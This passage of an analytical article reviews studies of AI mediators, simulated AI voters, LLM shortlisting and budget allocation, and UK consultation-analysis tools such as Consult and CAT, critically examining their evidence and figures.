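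In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and also wrote a statement for the group. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. They also had no critique round, so the comparison covers only first drafts. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is probably speed, since it took seconds and people took minutes.

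The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, participants also ranked statements higher when the machine had used their critiques than when it had ignored them, so the improvement wasn't only due to people valuing something they had worked on.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as if one person in every five groups had switched sides. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions didn't become less divided.

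This is good evidence that the procedure changes some minds, but weaker evidence that the AI is responsible, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement had won. The researchers also repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but nobody's view on Brexit changed much. There were no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a confidently stated mistake in someone's opinion could end up in the group's statement.

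### What happened to the minority

The machine appears to treat minorities fairly on the researchers' measure. They used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group's statement. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. Participants still tended to move towards the majority's position.

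However, a line from support to opposition can't distinguish between two reasons for the same position. Both kinds of opponent in Mill Street would sit at the same end, so a statement could give opposition its full 30% weight by discussing the disabled bays at length, without mentioning Eastfield.

The weights are also averages over many groups. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, favours majorities and gives no group a guarantee. They imagine an LLM that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters think the neutral statements are equally good but a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins.

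They propose a condition called the *proportional veto core*, which gives each group a veto that grows with its size. A group with a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than

1 − s

of the possible statements to it. The 30 opponents in Mill Street could together block any statement that they all ranked below more than 70% of the alternatives. The twelve who care about Eastfield would need to rank it below more than 88%. A small group can therefore stop the statements it finds worst, but it can't insist on one that it likes.

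Chooi and colleagues show how to find a statement that approximately meets this condition without asking everyone about every possible wording. They tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people. It worked reliably, while the Schulze method sometimes chose a statement that a minority should have been able to block. Common-ground statements written directly by an LLM usually did well too, but they did much worse when the LLM was poorly matched to the population. It is not yet known whether real groups would notice the difference.

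### Objections to the procedure

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that people using the Habermas Machine write and vote in private, and that their role shrinks to producing and rating opinions. He also thinks the design puts too much value on agreement. His point about privacy seems right, since participants don't answer each other directly. They do read other people's reasons in the group statement, and some change their minds, but the machine selects which reasons they see.

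Training a system to win endorsements also risks producing empty statements. All 100 Mill Street residents might endorse a statement that children deserve safe places to play, but it would be useless to the council. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse one because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but the system was trained to win endorsements and was not rewarded for describing disagreements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus.

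A mediator could instead be designed to help dissenters. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of doing this in groups where some members were junior to others. In one, an LLM posted its own counterarguments. In the other, it also reworded and posted private messages from a junior member. The first seemed safer because it showed that disagreement was acceptable without passing on anything the junior member had said. But when the rest of the group ignored the LLM's points, junior members felt there was less room for their own concerns. If a mediator raised the Eastfield argument and nobody responded, the twelve residents might be worse off than if it had not raised the argument at all.

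### A set of statements instead of one

Generative social choice uses LLMs to write a small set of statements instead of a single one. The set represents groups in proportion to their size, and its statements may contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced the idea, and Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended it in a follow-up with the same main title.

The follow-up sets a word limit for the whole set and divides it equally among the people, as the Method of Equal Shares divides money. An LLM drafts the statement that the most people would strongly support, and an LLM also predicts who those people are. If their combined shares cover the statement's length, it joins the set, and the supporters whose shares were needed to cover it are removed from the calculation. The process repeats with everyone else, gradually accepting weaker support.

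Suppose the council will read 100 words about Mill Street, so that each resident controls one. The 70 supporters can fill 70 words. The other two groups could get these statements:

> The car park has the clinic's only disabled bays. Keep them, or patients will struggle to get there. (18 words)

> Eastfield has no playground. It should get one before Mill Street does. (12 words)

If the LLM's predictions are right, no group whose share of the space is large enough for a statement can be left with something it likes much less. This guarantee weakens as the predictions get worse. It also prevents small groups from getting too much space. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would misleadingly suggest an even split, so their condition gives nine-tenths of the space to the nine.

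This is a fair way to show how opinion is divided but a poor way to pass on information. If only one resident knows that a gas main runs under the car park, her information gets one word. A city would need to collect facts that someone can check separately, however few people mention them.

Both papers used GPT-4o. In the original pilot, which had hundreds of participants, the system produced five statements representing Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The follow-up tested a newer version on drug reviews and on a discussion about improving a city, held on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The newer version did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

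For Mill Street, a single statement and a set of statements would have different uses. The Habermas Machine might find that most opponents would accept the playground if the disabled bays stayed, a compromise that a set of statements describing the original positions could miss. But if it tried to include the twelve as well, it might produce a promise that the city would "consider the needs of all districts". That sounds like an agreement, but the council would still have to decide which district comes first, a choice the set of statements would make clear.

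### Predicting what people would accept

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both rely on a model to predict what each person would agree with. Spangher and colleagues give some reason for caution. They asked LLMs to comment on proposed US regulations and compared the output with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what people had written. The models' points were more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most often with government commenters, on up to 68% of their claims, and least often with trade unions, on as little as 26%. Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't fix this.

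That was a harder task than mediation, because the models had to come up with comments, whereas a mediator starts from what each person has written. But if someone has written only a line or two, the mediator still has to guess much of what they think, and its guesses may lean the same way. *Habermolt* (2026) would rely on such guesses even more, because AI representatives would take part in the discussion so that people don't have to keep returning to it.

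Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should help people express and understand opinions but shouldn't draw conclusions for them. A city can apply this by checking the predictions with the people concerned. It could send the three Mill Street statements to all 100 residents and ask which one, if any, matches what they meant. If the twelve replied that their objection was really about the cost of the playground, the council would find out before the vote.

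## Simulations of AI that votes, shortlists or proposes allocations

A model that predicts which statement a resident would accept could also predict how she would vote. A city might then let the model vote for her, choose which projects reach the ballot, or divide the money. Researchers have simulated all three uses, mostly by giving a model some information about a past vote and comparing its output with what people chose. These simulations can measure how closely a model matches people's choices, but because no real money depends on the output, they can't show how residents would react to a budget a model had helped choose.

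### Simulated voters in Aarau and the United States

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) compared the votes of AI representatives with those of the real people they stood for. It simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, which were reruns of only five votes with different combinations of model, ballot, counting rule and personal information. Three of the five were US presidential elections, and most of the simulated voters were American. The other two were Aarau's 2023 participatory budget and a practice vote on five hypothetical projects in the survey that preceded it.

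The study measures agreement by comparing options in pairs. If a voter in Aarau chose the herb garden but not the children's disco, she preferred the garden to the disco. The AI ballot matches her on that pair if it also includes the garden and leaves out the disco. Her score is

matching pairs / all pairs on which she expressed a preference.

Suppose a voter chose three of Aarau's 33 projects. Each of the three ranks above the 30 she left out, which makes 90 pairs. If the AI ballot also has three projects but shares only one with hers, that project ranks above 28 others on both ballots, so the score is 28/90, or 31%.

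The table shows average agreement with individuals. For comparison, the last column gives the expected score of a random guess, which for Aarau is a ballot of one to three projects picked at random.

| Vote | Options | Agreement with individuals | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau, practice vote | 5 | 28% | 20–30% |
| Aarau, real vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3–9% |

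So in Aarau the models did about as well as guessing. These averages cover several models and ballot types, and the best model, GPT-4o mini, did somewhat better. The American result is well above chance, but the descriptions there included each person's ideology and party, which usually predict the vote. No survey answer predicts as clearly whether someone wants a project such as a herb garden.

### Why the winners matched better than the voters

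Agreement on which projects won was much higher. It averaged 69.9% under Equal Shares and Phragmén's rule, which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

One reason is that errors about individuals can cancel out. If five people want benches and five want trees, a model that gets all ten wrong still counts five votes for each.

The voting rule also matters, because Equal Shares selected more projects than the greedy rule in Aarau, and longer lists match better by chance. Equal Shares selected 17 of the 33 projects and the greedy rule selected 7. Two random lists of 17 agree on about 26% of pairs, compared with about 17% for two random lists of 7. Majumdar and colleagues corrected for this by keeping only the most popular Equal Shares winners, as many as the greedy rule had. This reduced the advantage of Equal Shares to 22.8%.

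Cheap projects need few supporters under Equal Shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed a random 80% of the real voters, about 83% of the winners stayed the same, or about 14 projects on a list of 17. A score of 69.9% on such a list also corresponds to about 14 shared winners, so simulating every voter worked roughly as well as counting a random fifth of the real ballots. This comparison is approximate because the 69.9% is an average over two rules and several models.

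AI representatives can change the result even when they get every project's vote total right. In the earlier example, ten voters shared 100,000. Six approved A, B and D, the other four approved only C, and Equal Shares funded A, B and C. Suppose AI representatives wrongly attributed four of B's six votes to C's supporters. The totals would stay the same, so the greedy rule would still fund A, B and D. But under Equal Shares, C's supporters would each pay 5,000 towards B, which they never approved. That would leave them 20,000 between them, and C would lose because it costs 40,000.

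### Standing in for people who stay away

The study's main case for AI representatives is that they could offset low turnout. To test this, the researchers needed to know what absent people would have chosen, so they used people who had voted and pretended that some of them hadn't. Of 252 voters who had also answered two surveys, they identified 126 with low engagement, 115 with low digital skills and 106 with low trust in institutions. They deleted some of these people's ballots, recounted the vote, and then filled the gaps with AI ballots. They measured how much of the lost agreement came back:

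recovery = (agreement with AI ballots − agreement without them) / (1 − agreement without them).

If deleting ballots lowers agreement with the original result to 80%, and adding AI ballots raises it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

When AI cast ballots on behalf of up to 94 of the 126 less engaged voters, recovery under Equal Shares was up to 50% higher than when AI stood in for randomly chosen voters. The benefit looks smaller when counted in projects. Targeting likely abstainers instead of random voters corrected, on average, 0.71 more projects under Equal Shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule.

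The people who stood in for absent residents had voted and completed two surveys, so they were probably among the more active people in Aarau. Residents who never vote may want different things. The models also had each person's survey answers, while a city would know much less about residents who never vote. Removing people's stated preferences about types of project reduced agreement more than removing any other information.

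Majumdar and colleagues have in mind AI voting on behalf of residents who would like to vote but face a barrier, such as an online form they can't use. They don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote. But a city can't tell the two groups apart from missing ballots alone, and if it knew which residents struggled with the form, it could send them a paper one.

### List order and missing variety

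In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues gave the ballot from the Zurich student experiment to two models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. Each model voted 180 times, once for each student, choosing five of the 24 projects each time. They measured the overlap between two ballots as the number of projects on both divided by the number on either. Two random ballots would score about 0.13. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.18 with no description of the student and 0.30 when it was given the student's district and interests. A score of 0.30 means that the ballots shared a little over two of their five projects.

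The researchers also reversed the order of the projects, which changed LLaMA-2's overall ranking so much that the new ranking was slightly closer to the opposite of the old one than to the old one. GPT-4 was less affected by this, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up. Each ballot came with a convincing explanation, so nobody reading them one at a time would have noticed a problem. People are sensitive to order too, as the online voters in Rio Grande do Sul were, but the Zurich experiment hadn't varied the order for students, so it's unclear whether the models or the students were more sensitive to it.

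The models' votes also varied less than the students'. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 mostly stayed close to 5. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, increased the variety. But random variety doesn't reproduce the students' actual disagreements, and the model's agreement with their overall ranking fell slightly.

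Giving GPT-4 descriptions of the voters made its votes more realistic but also more selfish. Students gave nearly half of their votes to their own district and favourite type of project, and GPT-4 gave even more to these when told what they were. An AI representative of this kind would tend to miss the votes people cast for someone else's benefit, such as a childless voter's support for a playground.

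Studies outside participatory budgeting have found the same lack of variety. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents kept only about 24% of the variance in people's answers to an international survey of values. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of digital twins, models built to imitate particular people. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) says that simulated members of minority groups tend to be caricatures. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to represent the people a vote has missed.

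Models do better when they have a person's earlier choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained LLMs on some of the choices Brazilians had made between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates' programmes in 2022, then tested them on the rest. The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed people always back their own side's candidate. According to Zambrano and colleagues, they were right 68% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of what all participants wanted than the sample alone. A city could reasonably use such an estimate as it uses a poll, to decide whom to ask next.

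### Predicting which proposals will be popular

Zambrano and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 could shortlist projects from six votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. They first gave the models the whole ballot and asked for the most popular 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of projects. The results were close to random, although shortlisting seems an easier job because the model only has to predict totals. Adding a list of the previous vote's winners made the results worse, partly because the models made more things up.

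The researchers then asked for a predicted number of votes for each project separately and ranked the projects by these predictions. In the best version, the prompt included the most similar projects from the previous vote, with their costs, districts and vote counts. The table compares Mistral's rankings with those of the best of six ordinary machine-learning models trained on the same past votes. A score of 0 is no better than chance, 0.5 means that about three-quarters of all pairs of projects are in the right order, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

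| Vote | Ordinary machine learning | Mistral without past votes | Mistral with similar past projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse 2024 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Wrocław 2017 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Wrocław 2018 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Warsaw 2022 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Warsaw 2023 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Warsaw 2024 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

When given past votes, the LLM matched or beat ordinary machine learning almost everywhere. Its scores for Warsaw without past votes are suspiciously good. The Warsaw results were public before Mistral Large 3 came out, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the projects in Toulouse and Wrocław, but they didn't check Warsaw.

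Even the best ranking would be a risky way to cut a list. In Toulouse, 72 of the 183 projects won funding, so a shortlist with every winner would need at least 72 projects even if the predictions were perfect. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that, with real predictions, such a shortlist might be almost as long as the full list. Their figures are hard to interpret, since one seems to imply that Wrocław's five winners fit in the top four places. But the conclusion also follows from the modest scores in the table, because a ranking that gets a quarter of pairs wrong will put some winners near the bottom.

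### How an old vote shapes the next ballot

A more accurate ranking could make unequal representation worse, because the model learns from whoever voted last time. In the earlier example, the tennis courts won when most of the votes came from North, but the night bus would have won if North and South had counted equally.

Suppose the city trains a shortlister on that vote. The next year, residents propose a basketball court and a late tram, but the ballot has room for only one. The model reasonably predicts that the court will be more popular, so it leaves the tram off the ballot. That year the city opens more polling stations in South, and turnout there catches up with North's. The tram might now have won, but South's new voters can't choose it. If they find nothing they want and stay at home the following year, the model's next data will again come mostly from North.

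Zambrano and colleagues included each project's district in the data they gave their models. A model could therefore learn that projects in a low-turnout district get few votes, and rank new ones there lower regardless of what they offer. The researchers used only anonymous data and removed details about Wrocław's voters. This protects privacy, but a city using this method couldn't tell from the data which groups' projects the model had learned to rank lower.

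The researchers acknowledge that their method favours the status quo. A project that the city has already built would score highly because people voted for it last time. Proposers might also start copying the wording of past winners. The researchers suggest using the predictions as only one factor in a ranking that people then review. A city could also rank projects separately within each district and fill a few places on the ballot by lottery. Voters would then see some projects that the model had ranked low, and their votes would show where the model was wrong.

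### Asking a model to divide the money

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave LLMs the whole job of choosing projects. The data came from 24 small votes run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. In one version, the models saw everyone's votes. In another, they saw only the voters' age, sex and education, and had to guess the voters' preferences. In a third, they saw descriptions of the votes in ordinary language, which GPT-4o had written from the numbers.

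The researchers scored each allocation by how much it satisfied the voters, compared with the allocation from a simple algorithm that picks the projects with the most support per dollar.

| What the model saw | Satisfaction compared with the algorithm | Kept to the budget and format |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 0.67 | 80% |
| No votes, only voters' characteristics | 0.68 | 72% |
| Votes described in words | 0.70 | 75% |

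Damle and Faltings take these results as a sign that LLMs can infer preferences when nobody has voted. But a model that does equally well with and without the votes may be bad at using votes. The algorithm, which needs only arithmetic, would score 1 by definition. One model spent just $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. Another allocation cost $815,825, and the model's explanation mentioned the problem but its answer wasn't corrected. The strongest model, Qwen2.5, did benefit from the votes when prompted to treat the task as an optimisation problem, scoring 0.90 with them and 0.82 without.

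The direct test of the models' guesses was also discouraging. The researchers compared the three-quarters of projects that each model expected to be most popular with the three-quarters that actually were most popular. The overlap ranged from 49% to 73%, depending on the model and prompt, while two random lists of that length would overlap by 75% on average. If the paper describes this measure correctly, the models were very poor at predicting what these voters wanted.

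### Voting rules written by an LLM

An LLM can also write a rule for counting votes instead of choosing projects itself. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had GPT-4o mini write short programs that score each project. A city would then fund projects in order of score, just as the greedy rule funds them in order of votes. The researchers repeatedly tested the programs on past participatory budgeting elections, kept the best ones and asked the model to improve them. They used 137 elections to develop the rules and another 480 to test them.

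One of the resulting rules gives each project the score

√(share of voters who approve it) / (1 + cost / budget).

The square root narrows the gap between popular and less popular projects, and the division penalises expensive ones. The table shows results for the larger votes that used approval ballots. Satisfaction is the money spent on projects a voter approved. The fairness score measures how close a rule comes to meeting a stricter version of the Equal Shares guarantee, which covers every member of a group instead of at least one.

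| Rule | Satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Equal Shares, with leftover money spent | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by the LLM | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The LLM's rules scored slightly higher than this version of Equal Shares on voter satisfaction and slightly lower on fairness. This is a respectable result for rules that fit in a few lines of code, but they have only done well on average and lack the proven fairness guarantee of Equal Shares. For the ten voters and their budget of 100,000, the rule above gives A and B 0.60 each, D 0.55 and C 0.45, so it would fund A, B and D, as the greedy rule does.

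The researchers also decided how much unfairness to allow by setting a threshold for the fairness score and penalising any rule that fell below it. A different threshold might have produced different rules, so people still made a value judgement when they chose the search program's settings. This is otherwise the most cautious of the AI tools tested here, because the rules still need people's ballots and the LLM's work ends before anyone votes. A council could debate the formula, print it on the ballot and let anyone check the count.

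### What LLMs fund when nobody has voted

A model given no ballots or comments has to base its allocation on its training and the wording of the request. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model divided each budget six times. The request listed 72 kinds of spending under 12 headings and described each country's main problems.

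The table compares the models' averages with typical European spending. It also shows what each heading would get if a model divided the money equally among the 72 lines.

| Heading | Typical real share | Average of the four models | Equal split of the 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | about 15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
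| Family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that LLMs reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pensions. That is plausible, and the request mentioned housing shortages in both countries, though it also mentioned ageing. But the shares for housing and employment are very close to what an equal split across the lines on the form would give. Housing had seven lines and pensions had five, so a model that spread the money fairly evenly would appear to prioritise housing. Repeating the experiment with one line for housing and ten for pensions would help to separate these explanations.

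The models' allocations differed widely. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. A single model's allocations could also vary, with DeepSeek giving Spanish health care anywhere from 7% to 24%. The shares are more informative than the study's significance tests, one of which reports 49.5 for a statistic that can't exceed 23 with 24 allocations.

Real spending isn't the correct answer either. Governments owe pensions to people who have paid in for decades, but a voter may still think housing deserves more. A council might treat a model's draft as neutral when the draft depends on the choice of model or the layout of a form. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their allocations moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with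 their own politics. So a biased draft could influence a budget even if people make the final decision.

A model's priorities can also vary. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined the political positions six LLMs expressed in writing tasks before Sweden's 2026 election. No model clearly favoured one party overall, and the positions depended on the issue and the task. A city would need to test a model on its own budget, with the wording it planned to use.

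### What a stronger model would fix

All of these studies used models that are now at least a year old, and some are much older.

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 | 2020 to early 2025 |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 |
| Damle and Faltings | Llama 3.1 70B in two versions, Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 |
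| Thach and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Zambrano and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 3 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 | 2024 and 2025 |

Current models would almost certainly avoid the arithmetic mistakes, because they can write and run code to add up project costs and apply Equal Shares exactly. They would probably also be less sensitive to the order of a list, and might write better voting rules.

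Predictions about individuals would be much harder to improve, because the descriptions leave out so much. Two neighbours with the same age, degree and survey answers may want different projects, and no model can distinguish between them using only that information. Majumdar and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the Aarau descriptions. It beat the LLMs by only 1.7% on individual ballots and 2.9% on winners, which suggests that the descriptions limited both methods.

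Richer data would help AI representatives predict residents' votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites work in which models predicted people's votes accurately from their previous votes on similar statements. But residents who have never voted have no such record, and they are the ones an AI representative is meant to help. Collecting other personal data about them would mean monitoring people who may have abstained because they distrust the city.

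For shortlisting, a model that better predicts the votes of the usual voters would also more closely reproduce their turnout bias. A newer model is also more likely to have been trained on past results, which would inflate its scores in tests on those votes.

### Prediction without consent

Even a perfect prediction of a resident's vote would not be a vote, because she hasn't authorised anyone to cast it and may not know it exists. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and that voting gives them an equal share of control, which a prediction does not. The resident lacks that control even if her predicted ballot counts as much as a neighbour's real one.

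She might also have changed her mind. A prediction based on her past opinions leaves out whatever she would have learned from the discussion. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) points out that a simulated person can start with the same opinion as a real one and still respond differently to new arguments. For example, a simulated Republican might become more hostile to Democrats after reading balanced arguments, whereas real people in organised discussions have tended to become less hostile.

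Consent is possible if residents choose to use an AI representative and keep control of it. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a digital twin that filled in surveys for people but answered only when its confidence was above 75%. It answered about 51% of the questions and left the rest to the person. Its answers were off by about one point on a seven-point scale. A voting assistant could work similarly, drafting the parts of a ballot it was confident about and asking the resident about the rest. If the resident then had to approve the ballot before it counted, the vote would be hers, and anyone who ignored the request would still count as not having voted.

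## AI in real public consultations

Governments already use AI to process public opinion, mostly for more modest tasks than casting votes or dividing money. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed 50 uses in 22 countries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped pay for the review, sorts these uses into nine categories in a summary with the same title (2026). Fifteen tools analyse what people have written, nine are assistants such as chatbots, eight translate and four help to run discussions. The other 14 include tools that transcribe speech, remove abuse or draw pictures of a redesigned street. None of the categories covers voting on residents' behalf or allocating a budget.

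The OECD reports that most adoption is ad hoc or in pilots, without saying how many of the 50 are pilots. It sorts the risks into five groups:

- ethical risks, such as biased data and opaque systems
- operational risks, such as invented content, privacy breaches and relying too much on the software
- exclusion of people with poor internet access or less common languages
- public resistance
- missed opportunities if governments don't use AI where it would help

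The foundation's summary also warns that AI can silence minority views, and that simulations could replace real participants with "synthetic citizens".

The chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* analyses cases found through desk research and acknowledges that its findings don't generalise. A city that tried a summariser and dropped it probably didn't publish a case study. The counts also treat a small workshop and a national consultation as one case each. They show which uses governments and suppliers publicise, but not how common each use is or how often it works.

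### Consult in Scotland

The UK government's Consult is one of the better-documented tools. A government team, the Incubator for AI, built it without an outside supplier, according to *Consult*, the science department's (DSIT's) official record of the tool. The code is public. An LLM reads the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. An LLM then labels each response with the themes it mentions, and officials can correct the labels. The process doesn't include a way for the people who wrote the responses to correct them.

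Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked Consult's labels, and the researchers scored each response with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision).

Recall is the share of the official's themes that Consult also found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted. Suppose a comment about the Mill Street playground mentions parking, disabled access and Eastfield, and Consult finds only the first two. Recall is 2/3 and precision is 1, so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. Consult can therefore miss the Eastfield argument entirely and still score above its Scottish average of 0.76, which many would call good.

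Officials left the labels unchanged on 60% of responses. The results were more worrying for views that weren't on the list of themes. Officials used the label "other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "other", they also removed "no reason given", which means they found a reason where Consult had recorded none. Some of the 793 were mistakes or a way of marking general hostility. But the officials concluded that Consult's first, longer list had contained most of the missing themes. Those themes were lost when the list was shortened and edited, and the officials thought they should have made fewer changes.

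The corrections moved themes by only about one place in the ranking on average. Makinson and colleagues call this effect negligible, and they say the ranking matters most for policy. But in the question they use as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, while the corrected counts were 250 and 329. An official who relied on the uncorrected output would have been wrong about the most common theme.

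According to the UK government, the consultation fed into a bill on cosmetic procedures. The bill concerns regulation rather than spending, and the test didn't examine whether the responses changed it.

### Checking a draft or starting from scratch

The Scottish officials saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, and the median check took 23 seconds. Reviewers in that position may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

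The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. CAT is a separate tool that uses Google's Gemini models, and the department developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. The department compared CAT's results with those of people who had worked independently and those of people who had corrected CAT's output.

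| Measure | People worked independently | People corrected CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for labelling responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring on the draft may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests covered different sets of questions and the department improved the tool along the way. The first column is still the better guide to what CAT can do alone. In that test, CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes that people had found, and on one question it missed 43%.

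CAT separately lists themes that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy, and officials review these as well. Consult's Scottish test suggests that this feature is needed. The department also found no systematic difference in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe.

A much larger test of Consult followed in 2025, on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which shares its title with the Scottish report, covers 87,738 responses checked by 125 people. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The report concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

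That doesn't follow, because all the reviewers started from Consult's labels. If two reviewers each correct a different 20 responses out of 100, each agrees with Consult on 80 but with the other on only 60. Reviewers who start from the same labels will often differ more from each other than from those labels, even if the labels are poor. Policy experts also gave further feedback on the themes between the two comparisons, which may have made the second one easier. A fair test would have people label the responses without seeing Consult's labels, as the Department for Transport did.

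The check on rankings also excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. On a question with 5,000 responses, 249 people could have raised the same point without affecting the result of the check. The team also tested whether Consult performed worse for disabled respondents and found no difference. But the test as a whole was meant to help the department decide whether to use Consult on the full consultation, so it couldn't show whether anyone's response affected spending on benefits.

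### What 50,000 responses were

Consult's most publicised job was the 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, experts could check only about 3,400 answers in that time, so they probably left most of the sorting unchecked.

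The same announcement reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two answers is easier than matching one, so these percentages aren't comparable. The F1 scores are more useful. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

The number of responses also needs explaining. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that only 1,605 of its 50,114 responses came through the official website, while about 96% came from four campaigns by organisations such as Surfers Against Sewage. The commission handled this well by reporting each campaign's total, noting where campaigns had increased the number of answers to a question, and keeping responses that didn't fit the questionnaire separate. Its own experts read the long submissions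 from water companies, regulators and charities.

This division of labour was sensible, but it meant that people read the evidence from organisations while AI only labelled most responses from the public. The UK government credits Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show that the 50,000 responses changed the decision.

### Bowling Green

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County asked residents what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. People posted ideas on the website Polis and voted on one another's. After voting closed, a Google tool called Sensemaker grouped the ideas, measured agreement and wrote a report, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents’ ideas*.

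This order has an advantage over Consult's because residents had already voted on the original wording of each idea, so the AI didn't have to estimate how much support each one had. Anyone with the vote data could check the levels of agreement in the report, but couldn't use that data to check whether the summary described the ideas well.

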